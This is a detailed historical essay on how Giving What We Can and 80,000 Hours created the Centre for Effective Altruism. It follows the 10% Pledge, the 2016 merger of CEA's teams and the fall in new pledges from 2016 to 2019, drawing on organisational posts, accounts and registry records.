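# Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism

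## How two Oxford groups created the Centre for Effective Altruism, 2009–2012

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is an organisation that asks people to promise to give at least 10% of their income, for the rest of their working lives, to the charities that can do the most good with it. This promise is now called the 10% Pledge and was previously called the Giving What We Can Pledge. GWWC began in Oxford in 2009 and is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then act on the answer. From 2012 until August 2024, GWWC was legally part of a charity that began as the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). GWWC had helped to create that charity with its sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice.

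### The pledge and its volunteers

Giving What We Can names three founders: Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford; his wife Bernadette Young, then a physician in training; and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, then surnamed Crouch. They launched the society on 14 November 2009 with 23 members, according to its anniversary post (Giving What We Can, 2019). The launch took place at Balliol College, and the student newspaper Cherwell covered it in *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity*. Ord had already persuaded the philosophers Peter Singer and Thomas Pogge to join.

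The first pledge was narrower than the present one. Members promised at least ten percent of what they earned, from that day until retirement, to whichever organisations could most effectively use it "to fight poverty in the developing world". Kaufman (2023), in *GWWC Pledge History*, followed the wording through archived copies of the website and found that it stayed specific to global poverty until late 2014. (Jeff Kaufman is a blogger whose wife once served as GWWC's president.)

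*Giving What We Can*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of research, traces the idea of a pledge to Ord's work on consequentialism, the view that what matters morally is how good the results are. Ord argued that a consequentialist should judge long-term commitments before single acts. It is hard to identify the moment at which someone who never gives to charity does wrong, and a person who reconsiders how much to give at every purchase will wear themselves out. Ord told BBC News, in *Toby Ord*, that he himself used to agonise in the supermarket over whether to buy the more expensive cereal. Pledging a fixed share of income settles the question once, and the donor can spend the rest without guilt. Ten percent was a share most people in rich countries could manage, and it had a precedent in the old practice of tithing. Ord himself went much further,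 promising to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year. He lowered that allowance to £18,000 after the first year and expected to give about £1 million over his career.

The other half of the idea was choosing where the money went. In the University of Oxford's *Are some charities 100 times better than others?*, Ord said that training one guide dog can cost £25,000, and that the same sum could cure more than 2,000 people of blindness in developing countries. GWWC therefore researched charities itself and published recommendations. By late 2012 its top choices were two deworming programmes and the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets.

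A year after its launch, GWWC had 64 members, who had pledged £14 million. That figure was a forecast of their lifetime giving, nearly £220,000 each, and very little of it had yet reached a charity. By late 2012, three years after the launch, GWWC had more than 250 members in 17 countries and $100 million in pledges. Volunteers did nearly all of the work behind this growth, as GWWC had no full-time staff until the summer of 2012. Balliol and two Oxford research centres, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Future of Humanity Institute, helped with administration and hosted events. Students organised too, and in 2010 Morgan founded an Oxford chapter with Max Deacon.

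### A separate organisation for careers

In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launched a second project, High Impact Careers. It focused on how people could do the most good with their working time rather than their money, which was GWWC's focus. The two groups overlapped heavily from the start. MacAskill was GWWC's managing director, and Todd had taken the GWWC pledge after a talk by Ord, according to 80,000 Hours' account of its history.

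The group launched publicly in November 2011 under a new name, 80,000 Hours, roughly the number of hours in a working life. A team member explained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, that only the name had changed. MacAskill argued on BBC radio's *Today* programme that a banker who gives away much of a large salary may do more good than a charity worker. 80,000 Hours called this "professional philanthropy"; it is now known as earning to give. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), more than 40 people had joined by then, and each could expect to save over 10,000 lives over a career.

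MacAskill (2016), in *Some Organisational Changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, gave four reasons for keeping 80,000 Hours separate rather than adding careers advice to GWWC. He and his colleagues worried that earning to give would make 80,000 Hours much more controversial than GWWC, and they wanted to keep the two messages apart. They also thought that donors and people looking for socially minded career advice were very different audiences. Some people were more excited by one project and some by the other, and a separate team could focus entirely on its own project.

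He wrote this five years after the event, but the launch supports the worry about controversy. GWWC's public manner was mild. Ord, for example, told the BBC that nobody was a bad person for not joining. 80,000 Hours launched publicly by defending bankers, three years after a banking crisis. GWWC depended on people making a public promise and on the goodwill of an Oxford college, so it had reason to distance itself from that argument. The claim about audiences looks weaker. Todd had come to the subject of careers through the pledge, and anyone who earns to give needs good charities to give to, which GWWC's research identified.

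### Choosing a name for a legal shell

In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) recalls that by August 2011 both groups were planning to incorporate as a charity so that they could hire paid staff, and that he was the one pushing for it. Although the groups had different messages, they could share one legal body, which was simpler than registering two. The first planned employees were Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan, both GWWC volunteers.

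The plan worked out as he describes only for Hutchinson, who took over from MacAskill as GWWC's executive director in the summer of 2012. Morgan lists herself in CEA's founding team for 2011, but she spent 2012 running The Life You Can Save, a poverty charity built around Singer's book of the same name. GWWC was incubating the charity at the time.

The umbrella organisation had only a working title, "High Impact Alliance". The directors also had no good word for people who lived the way they did, though they had come to think that the best thing any of them could do was to bring in more such people. They jokingly used "super-hardcore do-gooder". On 13 October 2011 MacAskill complained to the careers team that "do-gooder" was the current term "and it sucks".

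Some brainstorming followed, with people pairing words such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with "altruism", "benevolence" and "charity". In November the directors of the two groups decided to settle both questions by a vote. One of the organisers, who signed himself Tom, then went through the suggestions for the umbrella and noticed that most of them had the same parts: a word for the ethical position, a word for doing it well, and sometimes a word for a group. He sorted the options accordingly:

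| Part of the name | Options |
| --- | --- |
| The ethical position | altruist, do-gooder, utilitarian, humanist, empathetic, philanthropist, consequentialist, positive, benetarian |
| Doing it well | hardcore, dedicated, rational, professional, optimal, high impact, evidence-based, effective, biggest |
| The group | alliance, group, centre, community, institute, network, association |

The lists allow 567 three-part names. Tom asked everyone to send up to three combinations by 9 p.m. on Sunday, after which he would circulate a shortlist.

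The shortlist of fifteen names still included "High Impact Alliance", along with the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association, the Alliance for Rational Compassion, the Optimal Altruism Network and the Big Visions Network. Hutchinson preferred "rational altruism". People from Leverage, a group outside Oxford interested in the same ideas, wanted "strategic altruism", and MacAskill was pushing for "effective altruism". The Centre for Effective Altruism won on 5 December 2011, by what MacAskill remembers as a clear margin, and nobody felt strongly enough to mind the result.

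Some details of the vote are uncertain. A comment below MacAskill's 2014 post, apparently by him, puts an "Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism" in second place, but that name is not among the fifteen names. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) dates the vote to 3 December, but the 2014 post's date of 5 December is better supported. MacAskill wrote the post with the old emails in front of him, and 5 December 2011 was a Monday, which fits a shortlist sent out after a Sunday deadline. Both sources list the same seventeen voters, including Ord, Todd, Hutchinson, Morgan and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, though in 2014 MacAskill was not certain that the list was complete.

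MacAskill writes that the people who chose the name intended CEA to have no public presence and to "just be a legal entity". He thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on, and argued about this with Mark Lee, one of the voters, and Geoff Anders. Both expected it to spread, and MacAskill concedes that they turned out to be right.

The name took a while to catch on. 80,000 Hours put up a page about effective altruism on 5 March 2012, but a week later Kaufman was still comparing names such as "smart giving" and "optimal philanthropy" in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012). In February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, had used "effective altruist" before the vote, in a 2007 blog post, though he later said that crediting him with coining the term might be too generous.

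### 2011 or 2012

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* puts the organisation's founding in 2011, while the University of Oxford's case study describes it as a registered charity since 2012. Both are right, because the dates refer to different events. The legal dates come from Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, the company's filing history under its present name, and from the Charity Commission's *Governance Effective Ventures Foundation*.

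| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| About August 2011 | GWWC and 80,000 Hours decide to incorporate together |
| 5 December 2011 | The vote on the name |
| 23 February 2012 | Incorporation of the company, number 07962181 |
| Summer 2012 | First full-time staff |
| 9 October 2012 | Companies House registers amended articles and a statement of objects |
| 20 November 2012 | The Charity Commission registers the charity, number 1149828 |

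At the end of 2011, the Centre for Effective Altruism had a plan, a name and a group of volunteers, but it could not employ anyone or own anything. For questions about staff, money and legal responsibility, its founding date is therefore 2012. The first employees started that year, after the company was incorporated but before it was registered as a charity, which suggests that the lack of a company had kept the volunteers from hiring staff. The October amendments look like preparation for the charity registration six weeks later.

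In February 2013 the company's directors were Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead, who were therefore legally responsible for both projects. Two of the three were founders of GWWC. Although GWWC was formally a project of CEA, CEA's registered office was care of Giving What We Can, at the Uehiro Centre, until that month.

The charity's purposes also show where it came from. English charities must state their "objects", the purposes they may spend money on, and the Charity Commission's *Governing document Effective Ventures Foundation* sets out three in particular. The first is to make charities and the use of charitable resources more efficient and effective, with a view to better fundraising and planned giving. The second is to educate people about the ethics of career choices. The third is to prevent or relieve poverty through research into its causes and the best ways to reduce it. The first and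 third describe GWWC as it was in 2012, including its concern with poverty, and the second describes 80,000 Hours.

Neither effective altruism nor building a movement appears in the objects. But the three purposes are only examples, and the clause before them lets the trustees pursue any purpose that is charitable under English law. They could therefore take in new projects without rewriting the document. They began almost at once, with The Life You Can Save and Effective Animal Activism, an offshoot of 80,000 Hours that became Animal Charity Evaluators. Nine years later, when the charity was also running conferences and an online forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* still listed the same three objects.

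### Two things called CEA

Those later activities gave the name "CEA" a second meaning. Kaufman (2022), in *CEA Disambiguation*, describes how the umbrella body gradually took on work of its own: conferences, support for local groups, the forum, and help with problems inside the community. The people doing this work amounted to an organisation, which was also called "CEA". This made a statement such as "80,000 Hours is part of CEA" ambiguous, because 80,000 Hours belonged to the umbrella body but not to the team that ran the conferences.

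The 2021 accounts use "CEA" in two senses within a few pages. In the section on governance, CEA is the registered charity, whose trustees are responsible for everything it does. In the section on objectives, CEA is one of the charity's five projects, along with 80,000 Hours and GWWC. Here, "CEA the charity" means the legal entity, number 1149828, and "CEA the organisation" means the team that builds the effective altruism community. As the operations team explained in *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*, the charity's board eventually dealt with the confusion by renaming the charity. It became the Effective Ventures Foundation, a change announced in September 2022, and the organisation inside it kept the name "Centre for Effective Altruism".

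## Separate teams in one charity, and the decision to merge them, 2012–2016

By the end of 2015, the umbrella charity that GWWC and 80,000 Hours had set up contained five teams. The three newer teams were the Global Priorities Project, which did research and policy work with the Future of Humanity Institute; Effective Altruism Outreach, which ran the movement's conferences; and a Central team, which handled operations for the others. In what MacAskill called a "federal" model, the teams shared trustees and operations staff, but each kept its own leader, budget and public message.

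### GWWC as one of the teams

In June 2013 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, spoke to Hutchinson and to Robert Wiblin, GWWC's research director. GWWC then had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Giving What We Can on June 19, 2013* (2013). Hutchinson worked half-time because she was finishing a PhD. Wiblin worked full-time but spent a fifth of his hours on 80,000 Hours, so GWWC effectively had 1.3 staff, plus several interns. Its budget was about £11,000 a month.

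Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead, the trustees of the whole charity, gave the staff official guidance at quarterly board meetings. According to Giving What We Can, it also had an advisory committee of its own members, and from the end of 2012 the staff presented a review and a plan to the committee and the trustees every six months. The advisers considered only GWWC but had no power over it, while the trustees, who did, also had to consider 80,000 Hours.

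GWWC gained mostly administrative support from sharing a charity. Giving What We Can (2013) advertised for a finance and fundraising manager in an Operations division that also served 80,000 Hours. The previous intern there had helped to write budgets, set up a charity in the United States and create book-keeping systems almost from scratch. A team of 1.3 people could hardly have done all that itself. Later in 2013 the organisations also moved into shared offices at the university.

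GWWC's top priority was new members. It had gained about 100 a year for two years, fewer than it had hoped, and most came through university chapters. Paid staff made little difference at first. Of the people who were still members in 2015, 100 had joined in 2011, when volunteers did everything, 102 in 2012 and 118 in 2013. Beckstead wrote in a 2013 review that it was very unclear how many people had joined because of the staff rather than through organic growth.

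Sending a short message to a very large number of people had produced few pledges, so in the second half of 2013 the staff tried events, personal follow-up and an easier joining process instead. Giving What We Can (2014) reported that more than 80 people joined in those six months, almost twice as many as in the first half of the year. Hutchinson (2015), in *Updates from Giving What We Can*, counted 589 new pledges in the year to June 2015, which took the membership to 1,118.

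By February 2016 the team list had nine names, and GWWC was still raising its own money. In *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas!*, Hutchinson (2015) asked donors to fund a 2016 budget of £475,000, more than three times the 2013 rate of spending. The appeal raised around £370,000, which was enough for GWWC to offer two people jobs. It would not have done so had it raised less than £325,000.

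GWWC's independence had limits, which *Giving What We Can's 6 monthly update* (Hutchinson, 2016) mentions in passing. A change in how the teams split the Central team's costs cut GWWC's budget by roughly £50,000. GWWC wrote its own salary guidelines, but they were close to those of 80,000 Hours and Effective Altruism Outreach, and the trustees had asked for guidelines rather than a rigid policy.

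### The Trust and the money members gave

GWWC also had a second charity beside it. The Giving What We Can Trust collected donations and passed them on to the charities GWWC recommended. Through it, UK donors could support several charities with one payment and get tax relief even on gifts to organisations abroad. Its deed, dated 22 May 2013, limited it to preventing or relieving poverty, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document GIVING WHAT WE CAN TRUST*. The sums it handled grew quickly, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017* (2016) shows:

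| Period | Donations | Donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | £440,000 | 708 |
| 2015 | £1.2 million | 1,923 |
| January–September 2016 | £1.3 million | 1,765 |

From the start of 2014 to the middle of 2015, 82% of these donors had neither taken the pledge to become members nor signed up as "try givers", who commit to giving a share they choose for a limited time.

Giving What We Can (2017) explained that the Trust was a separate charity because the staff had expected donors to prefer that. Few donors noticed the difference. The Trust had little independence anyway, since all its trustees were CEA employees and CEA legally controlled it. The poverty clause had also become a nuisance, because many members wanted to give to other causes. In April 2017 CEA added the Trust's charities to its donation platform, Effective Altruism Funds. The Trust left the register on 13 November 2017 and its money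 went to CEA the charity, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance GIVING WHAT WE CAN TRUST*.

Members made most of their donations directly to charities. They recorded $6.94 million in donations for 2015, but only £367,000 of the Trust's income that year came from members. The Centre for Effective Altruism believed that members would not have given 36% of the $6.94 million, about $2.5 million, without its work.

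The 36% rests on members' own reports of what they would have done. Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* sets out how the staff had calculated such a share a year earlier. For each member they took

(pledged percentage − percentage the member would have given anyway) ÷ pledged percentage

and averaged the results. Someone who pledged 10% and would otherwise have given 4% counts as 0.6. The average for 2014 was 51%, which the staff then applied to the total given to top charities. This is only right if large and small donors are alike in how much the pledge changed their giving, because the average gives a student and a banker the same weight.

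When members joined, they estimated how much they would have given otherwise. GWWC once tried asking again later, but the longer people had been members, the stranger they found it to imagine never having joined. The estimates could overstate or understate GWWC's effect. Some people who said they would have given 10% regardless also told the staff that the pledge helped them stick to it, but the formula gives GWWC no credit for them.

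The total is uncertain too, and probably too low, because it counts only donations that members logged on GWWC's website. In early 2016, 45% of members had never signed in to the page for logging them. For 2014, GWWC could say only that between 45% and 80% of those who had joined before that year had kept their pledge. The lower figure counts everyone who reported too little as having failed, and the upper one excludes them. About 14% of the donations that members recorded went to CEA, the charity that housed GWWC.

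### A pledge for every cause

GWWC still focused on one cause in 2013, but it widened its pledge twice in 2014. Kaufman found that between February and June, the promise to "fight poverty" became a promise to "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". He could find no public discussion of the change. The new wording was broad enough for a member to argue that preventing a global catastrophe was the best way to help people in poor countries. Some members were already giving to the Future of Humanity Institute for that reason.

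The larger change came after a public argument. *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* (Hutchinson, October 2014) proposed dropping the pledge's reference to developing countries altogether, so that members would give to whichever organisations could most effectively "improve the lives of others". This would open the pledge to people who thought animal charities did the most good.

Her main reason was that MacAskill and Singer were both about to publish books on effective altruism, and she feared the term would become popular without changing what anyone did. She thought it would keep a definite meaning if everyone in the movement took the same 10% pledge. Hutchinson and her colleagues had considered running a second, cause-neutral pledge at Effective Altruism Outreach. They decided against it because GWWC already had the membership system, the community and the credibility, and because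 an earlier experiment with two pledges had confused people. GWWC's mission, branding and charity research would stay focused on poverty.

Many members disliked the idea. The objection with the most votes was that nearly every morally serious person agrees with helping the very poor, whereas it is much harder to win support for work on animal welfare and the far future. Its writer argued that GWWC could bring in people who would never join an "effective altruist" organisation, and feared that its mission would be "incrementally hollowed out" to suit people who regarded poverty as a distraction. Another member had joined because GWWC was not a club for effective altruists in general. A third thought the staff meant to push the change through regardless. Hutchinson denied this and said the members she had consulted were about evenly split.

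Other people said they would sign the new pledge but not the old one. Some already gave to poverty charities but did not want to promise a lifetime of donations to a cause they might change their minds about. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that separate pledges for poverty, animals and the future would force donors to "unpledge" every time they learned something new.

One critic pointed out that most of these prospective members were already giving, or planning to, so their pledges would lead to little new giving. Hutchinson agreed that their joining would probably have minimal direct benefit. The case for the change therefore depended on what a common pledge would do for the movement, and GWWC was being asked to use its reputation for fighting poverty to serve that movement. Hutchinson wrote that the staff and trustees were all inclined to go ahead, and the new wording was on the website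 by 7 January 2015.

The effect of the wording change on growth is hard to isolate. GWWC gained about 30 new members in an ordinary month in 2014 and about 50 in 2015, but students in Cambridge ran a pledge drive in the same weeks that the wording changed, and Hutchinson credited that drive with around 80 people who would not otherwise have joined. The effect on GWWC's identity is easier to see. In April 2014 its stated vision was a world without extreme poverty. Two years later, *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral* (Hutchinson, 2016) described it as "fundamentally cause neutral" and gave its aim, shared with the rest of CEA, as a world in which everyone, animals included, is happy and free. The objector who had worried about the mission had a point, because although the recommended charities still worked in global health, little now separated GWWC's purpose from CEA's.

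### The case for merging

In July 2016 the trustees decided to merge four of the five teams, and MacAskill announced it on 23 July. He had four complaints about the federal model.

GWWC and EA Build, a project of Effective Altruism Outreach, were both trying to help local groups grow, and this duplication confused the groups, donors and staff. Joint decisions were slow because anything that affected every team went to a committee of all their leaders. The public had stopped telling the teams apart and spoke of CEA as one organisation. Money and recruits had also become much easier to find, so CEA had less need for separate projects to attract them.

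These complaints countered some of the original arguments for separate teams. One argument had been that different projects could try different ideas and cultures, but MacAskill now thought that a single organisation could start and stop experiments faster. Another was that a donor might care about only one project, which mattered less once funding was plentiful. The worry about controversy had also faded. Hutchinson had remarked during the argument over the pledge that 80,000 Hours had become "way less controversial", and GWWC no longer needed protection from it.

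MacAskill did not answer two of the old arguments, about different audiences and undivided attention. Both mattered more to GWWC than to the other merging teams. GWWC had a large audience of its own, many of whom cared about poverty but had no interest in a movement, and its results depended on staff whose whole job was to find new members and keep in touch with existing ones.

The evidence for the complaints is uneven. The two teams' work on local groups did overlap, and they set up a joint project on it in October 2015. That evidently did not end the confusion, since the Centre for Effective Altruism listed it among its mistakes at the end of 2016. But this was a dispute over which team should do the work, and the trustees could have settled it by choosing one. MacAskill's description is the only evidence that decisions were slow. He also gave a reason for merging that was unrelated to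 structure, which was that he was free to lead now that the publicity for his book had died down and the university had cut his teaching.

### The new structure

MacAskill became chief executive and remained a trustee, so he sat on the board that oversaw him. Two divisions reported to him. Tara Mac Aulay, the chief operating officer, led Community and Outreach, which covered local groups, conferences, marketing, the websites and the Trust. Michael Page, a new recruit, led Special Projects, which covered policy, research on how to compare causes, and advice to wealthy donors. The advisory work grew out of GWWC's research team, which would stop compiling its own list of recommended charities.

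80,000 Hours stayed out of the merger because it was by far the most autonomous of the five teams, did not overlap with the others, and was moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. CEA would remain its fiscal sponsor, receiving its money and employing its staff, while 80,000 Hours ran itself.

GWWC kept its name, website and pledge but lost its separate team and its director, Hutchinson. She moved to work on a plan for an academic institute on effective altruism at Oxford, and MacAskill named nobody to replace her. New local groups would be encouraged to call themselves effective altruism groups, as most founders were already doing.

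He also announced two changes of emphasis. CEA would pay more attention to cause neutrality, "rather than a focus on global poverty", and to means neutrality, "rather than a focus on donation". Means neutrality meant comparing donations, careers, research and policy as ways of doing good, and preferring whichever did the most. GWWC had been founded to focus on both poverty and donation. Its new pledge had already dropped the focus on poverty, but it was still a pledge to donate 10% of one's income. In the merged organisation, work on the pledge would have to compete for staff time with work on every other way of doing good.

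### What donors asked

Readers of the announcement were mostly pleased. One said that the overlap between projects had made him sceptical of several of them, but that he was now much more excited about CEA. Others welcomed the Oxford institute and the research on theory. Nobody asked who would look after the pledge. Most of the doubts were about policy work, which some thought risky for the movement's best-known organisation, and about whether MacAskill's strengths lay in management.

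A donor asked whether projects would still raise their own funds and whether people could earmark gifts for one of them. MacAskill replied that CEA would raise money for everything, and that he would lead the fundraising. He had never found earmarking reliable. If one person restricts £10,000 to GWWC, other donors see that GWWC needs less and give elsewhere, so it may end up little better off. He suggested, though it was not yet policy, that CEA accept almost only unrestricted gifts and ask each donor for a non-binding "vote" on how to use the money. Money already restricted to a project would still go to it unless the donors agreed otherwise.

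Donors who cared mainly about the pledge also lost a way of judging it. GWWC had estimated in 2015 that every dollar it spent would move around $103 to its top charities, after allowing for what members would have given anyway. CEA gave no such ratio in *CEA is fundraising winter 2016* (2016), saying that it had made sense for GWWC "when it was an independent organisation" but not for CEA's mix of activities. The last separate review of GWWC's progress listed in its *Our Reviews* covers the year to June 2015. Donors could still earmark money for GWWC's work, and CEA's accounts for the year to June 2018 show restricted funds for it.

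## Giving What We Can with few staff inside CEA, 2016–2020

After the merger of July 2016, no team had GWWC's pledge as its main job. The people who looked after the pledge, website and members worked for CEA's Community and Outreach division and had other projects too. In its appeal for 2017, CEA described the pledge as "not a distinct project but a route to impact". It still kept new pledges as one of its core metrics, and judged its conferences, newsletter and main website partly by how many each produced. It counted 23 people who took the pledge at or soon after its 2016 Effective Altruism Global conference, and about ten new visitors to its website who did so each month.

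Membership grew quickly at first. In September 2016, 106 people joined, the most in any month outside the Christmas giving season, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, September 2016* (2016). The merged organisation then concentrated on a winter pledge drive, with Facebook adverts and free copies of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. GWWC gained 80% more members between October 2016 and January 2017 than in its next best four months. In mid-January 2017, CEA stopped concentrating on membership. Its neglect of GWWC therefore began about six months after the merger, following GWWC's best months yet for recruitment, although CEA has since dated the neglect from the merger itself.

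Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker and CEA's largest new funder, still valued the pledge highly. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $2.5 million to CEA. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* lists pledges first among CEA's most valuable results. By April 2017 members had pledged to give $1.4 billion over their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy expected them to give only a fraction of this, but thought it would include at least $150 million that effective charities would not otherwise have received. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its history. Beckstead, who investigated the grant, was also a CEA trustee, so this was not an outsider's judgement. The grant was mainly for new staff, higher salaries, local groups, conferences and a grants programme, with no sum set aside for the pledge.

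### The end of charity research

In 2014 GWWC still publicly disagreed with GiveWell about GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In July 2016 MacAskill announced that GWWC would simply recommend GiveWell's top charities. GWWC's own list overlapped with GiveWell's and relied heavily on its research, and he thought having two similar lists confused people. By the end of the year, CEA considered it a mistake that GWWC had spent so much on evaluating the same charities and programmes as GiveWell.

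GWWC's three researchers, Marinella Capriati, Hauke Hillebrandt and James Snowden, became a team that advised large donors. MacAskill had noticed that some of these donors wanted evidence-based advice but had already chosen a cause, such as disaster preparedness, that GiveWell's top charities did not cover. The team wrote nine reports for donors at Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to commit money to good causes. It also advised the former prime minister Gordon Brown and Alwaleed Philanthropies, a $30 billion foundation.

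The team's advice led Founders Pledge clients to give £227,585 to charities recommended by GiveWell, less than the team had hoped. In December 2016 CEA estimated a 35% chance that it would keep focusing on tailored advice, though it expected to keep looking for new giving opportunities. Snowden was investigating whether regulating pesticides could prevent suicides. A former CEA researcher, evidently Snowden, recalls in a post for GiveWell that CEA discontinued the work before he had finished. CEA had concluded that its researchers' expertise overlapped too much with that of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for them to add much, and Snowden went to work for GiveWell.

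The decision to end GWWC's research is easy to defend on research grounds. Donors lost a second opinion, but GiveWell had far more capacity to evaluate charities well. GWWC published little between January 2017 and September 2018, yet the number of new visitors to its website fell by only 15%, because many people arrived through search engines. The larger loss was the researchers themselves, who had now followed GWWC's director into other work.

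### One person with another full-time job

From 2017 to 2020, the main person responsible for GWWC was Julia Wise. She already had a full-time role in community health, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we’ve made*, last updated in January 2024. In that role she advised local groups and was the person to contact about problems within the effective altruism community. The technical staff also divided their time among several large projects, so faults on GWWC's website could last a long time:

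- In 2017 the form for taking the pledge did not work for two weeks.
- CEA moved members to a new system for recording donations, which for more than a year could not record recurring ones.
- The "How rich am I?" calculator, which shows visitors where their income stands in the world, used increasingly outdated statistics until 2019.

Members also heard from GWWC less often. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes*, last updated in April 2023, gives the same account.

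GWWC probably lost few pledges directly because of these faults. At 2017's average rate, about 35 people would have joined in the two weeks when the form was broken, and some of them presumably came back. Neglecting donation records may have mattered more, because they were GWWC's only regular evidence that members kept their promise. After 2017, staff stopped sending repeated reminders to log donations, and Wise suspected this was why members recorded less for 2018. She expected the reminders to resume in spring 2019. A website redesign had also removed the public graph of membership, so outsiders could not easily see how GWWC was doing.

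Some of GWWC's earlier growth had come from methods CEA regretted. Between 2014 and 2017, CEA encouraged student groups to run pledge drives, and some young people took the pledge without anyone urging them to think hard about a career-long commitment. In some of its messages, CEA presented the pledge as something to do quickly. People were also unsure whether the pledge bound them whatever happened or could be ended. In 2017, CEA added answers to the website and began to stress careful thought. It recommended Try Giving, the temporary pledge, to people who could not yet predict their finances.

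### How far new pledges fell

Giving What We Can's own data give the number of pledges by the year they started:

| Year | New 10% Pledges | New temporary pledges | Median age of people taking the 10% Pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 399 | 125 | 23.7 |
| 2015 | 687 | 292 | 24.5 |
| 2016 | 979 | 506 | 24.5 |
| 2017 | 920 | 377 | 25.2 |
| 2018 | 618 | 383 | 25.0 |
| 2019 | 533 | 335 | 26.0 |

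New 10% Pledges fell by 46% between 2016 and 2019. GWWC still grew every year, but by less each time. Priorities changed in January 2017, but most of the fall came in 2018. The winter drive had run into 2017 and raised that year's total.

Counting from mid-January 2017 avoids this problem. From then until September 2018, GWWC gained 1,152 members, down 25% from 1,528 in the equally long period before. (Comparing this with the annual totals suggests that roughly 200 of 2017's pledges came in the first two weeks of January.) But membership growth had been accelerating, so this comparison may understate what GWWC lost. If earlier growth had continued along a quadratic curve, the shortfall would be about a third, compared with about half for a cubic curve and 70% for an exponential one.

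I would not put much weight on the higher figures. All three curves end at the peak of GWWC's most intensive drive, which makes the earlier trend look steeper than it was. The true figure could even be below 25%, because the earlier period includes two Christmas giving seasons and the later period includes only one.

The drives clearly worked. New pledges jumped in the winters of 2014, 2015 and 2016, when there were drives, but not comparably in 2012, 2013 or 2017, when there were none. Running a drive takes staff time, so this is the best evidence that staffing mattered. Part of the growth lost without drives, however, was of a kind CEA no longer wanted. People who joined in 2014 had the lowest median age of any year's new members, and the median rose as the drives stopped, which fits CEA's worry about students.

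Publicity for *Doing Good Better* explains less of the fall. Between the book's publication in July 2015 and late 2016, 143 new members, 12% of everyone who joined, said they had first heard of GWWC by reading it. If that share held throughout 2016, the book introduced about 117 of that year's members to GWWC. Losing all of them would account for about a quarter of the fall to 2019. The book's effect could be larger, because it may also have persuaded people who had heard of GWWC elsewhere, or smaller, because some readers must have kept joining after 2016.

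Interest in effective altruism was weakening too. By 2018 fewer people were searching for it on Google or reading its Wikipedia article. CEA had also ended the Facebook campaign that had roughly tripled the newsletter's subscribers. Staff alone do not guarantee growth. GWWC had a dedicated team in 2023, yet new pledges fell to 584 from 1,520 the year before. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* attributes the slower growth of that period partly to slower growth in the wider movement, and partly to GWWC not shifting its strategy towards pledges until early 2024. Staffing may still have mattered, since new pledges almost doubled in 2020, when GWWC again had its own leader.

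Lack of staff time therefore probably explains a large part of the fall, mainly because nobody was running drives or following up with interested people. The data don't allow a more exact answer.

In its review of 2017, CEA instead attributed the slowdown to its new emphasis on the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment. If that were the main cause, many hesitant people should have taken the temporary pledge, as CEA was recommending. But new temporary pledges fell by a quarter in 2017 and were a third below their 2016 level by 2019. The new emphasis may have put some people off, but a general loss of effort fits the declines in both pledges better.

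### Why the pledge had a low priority

CEA blames the number of its projects for how few staff worked on Giving What We Can. At the beginning of 2019 it had 20 staff and ten projects that took up significant time, including two series of conferences, an online forum, two grant programmes and a donation platform. CEA had already listed having too many projects as a mistake in December 2016 and made focus a goal for 2017, but it launched Effective Altruism Funds and Effective Altruism Grants that year and a programme of grants for local groups in 2018. Money was not the obstacle, as CEA spent £1.3 million in 2016 and had a core budget of $5 million for 2019. Yet it started 2019 with slightly fewer staff than the 23 full-time equivalents it reported at the end of 2016.

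CEA also had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019. It now says that this turnover frequently changed its vision of what to work on, and that the board gave new leaders too little guidance. CEA lists this as a cause of its mistakes in general, without linking it to GWWC specifically. The turnover plausibly affected GWWC, though, because each new leader would have had to decide afresh whether to rebuild a project that had no team to argue for it. When the leadership changed again in early 2019, CEA postponed its review of 2018 and its plans for the coming year.

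Having too many projects and leaders explains why some of CEA's work suffered, but CEA's strategy better explains why GWWC in particular did. MacAskill had said at the merger that CEA would move away from its focus on donation. In its appeal for 2019, CEA described its work in terms of a funnel, with many people who had just discovered effective altruism at the top and a few deeply committed ones at the bottom. In 2018 it had concentrated on those at the bottom, who already gave much of their time or money, and helped them improve their plans or start working full-time on the problems CEA thought most pressing.

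The pledge fits poorly into such a strategy because most people can take it without changing jobs, and a pledge drive reaches people early in their involvement. CEA planned to widen its support in 2019, and gave taking the temporary pledge as an example of how someone might start to engage before CEA helped them take "the next steps". The same appeal described GWWC as one of several ways CEA coordinated donations.

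Some commentators see slow growth as a choice. *Responses and testimonies on EA growth*, a collection of replies about why the movement had not grown faster, includes the argument that several groups deliberately gave up mass marketing in the hope of attracting fewer people who understood the ideas better. CEA had reason to think this way, since Open Philanthropy had criticised its marketing as overly aggressive.

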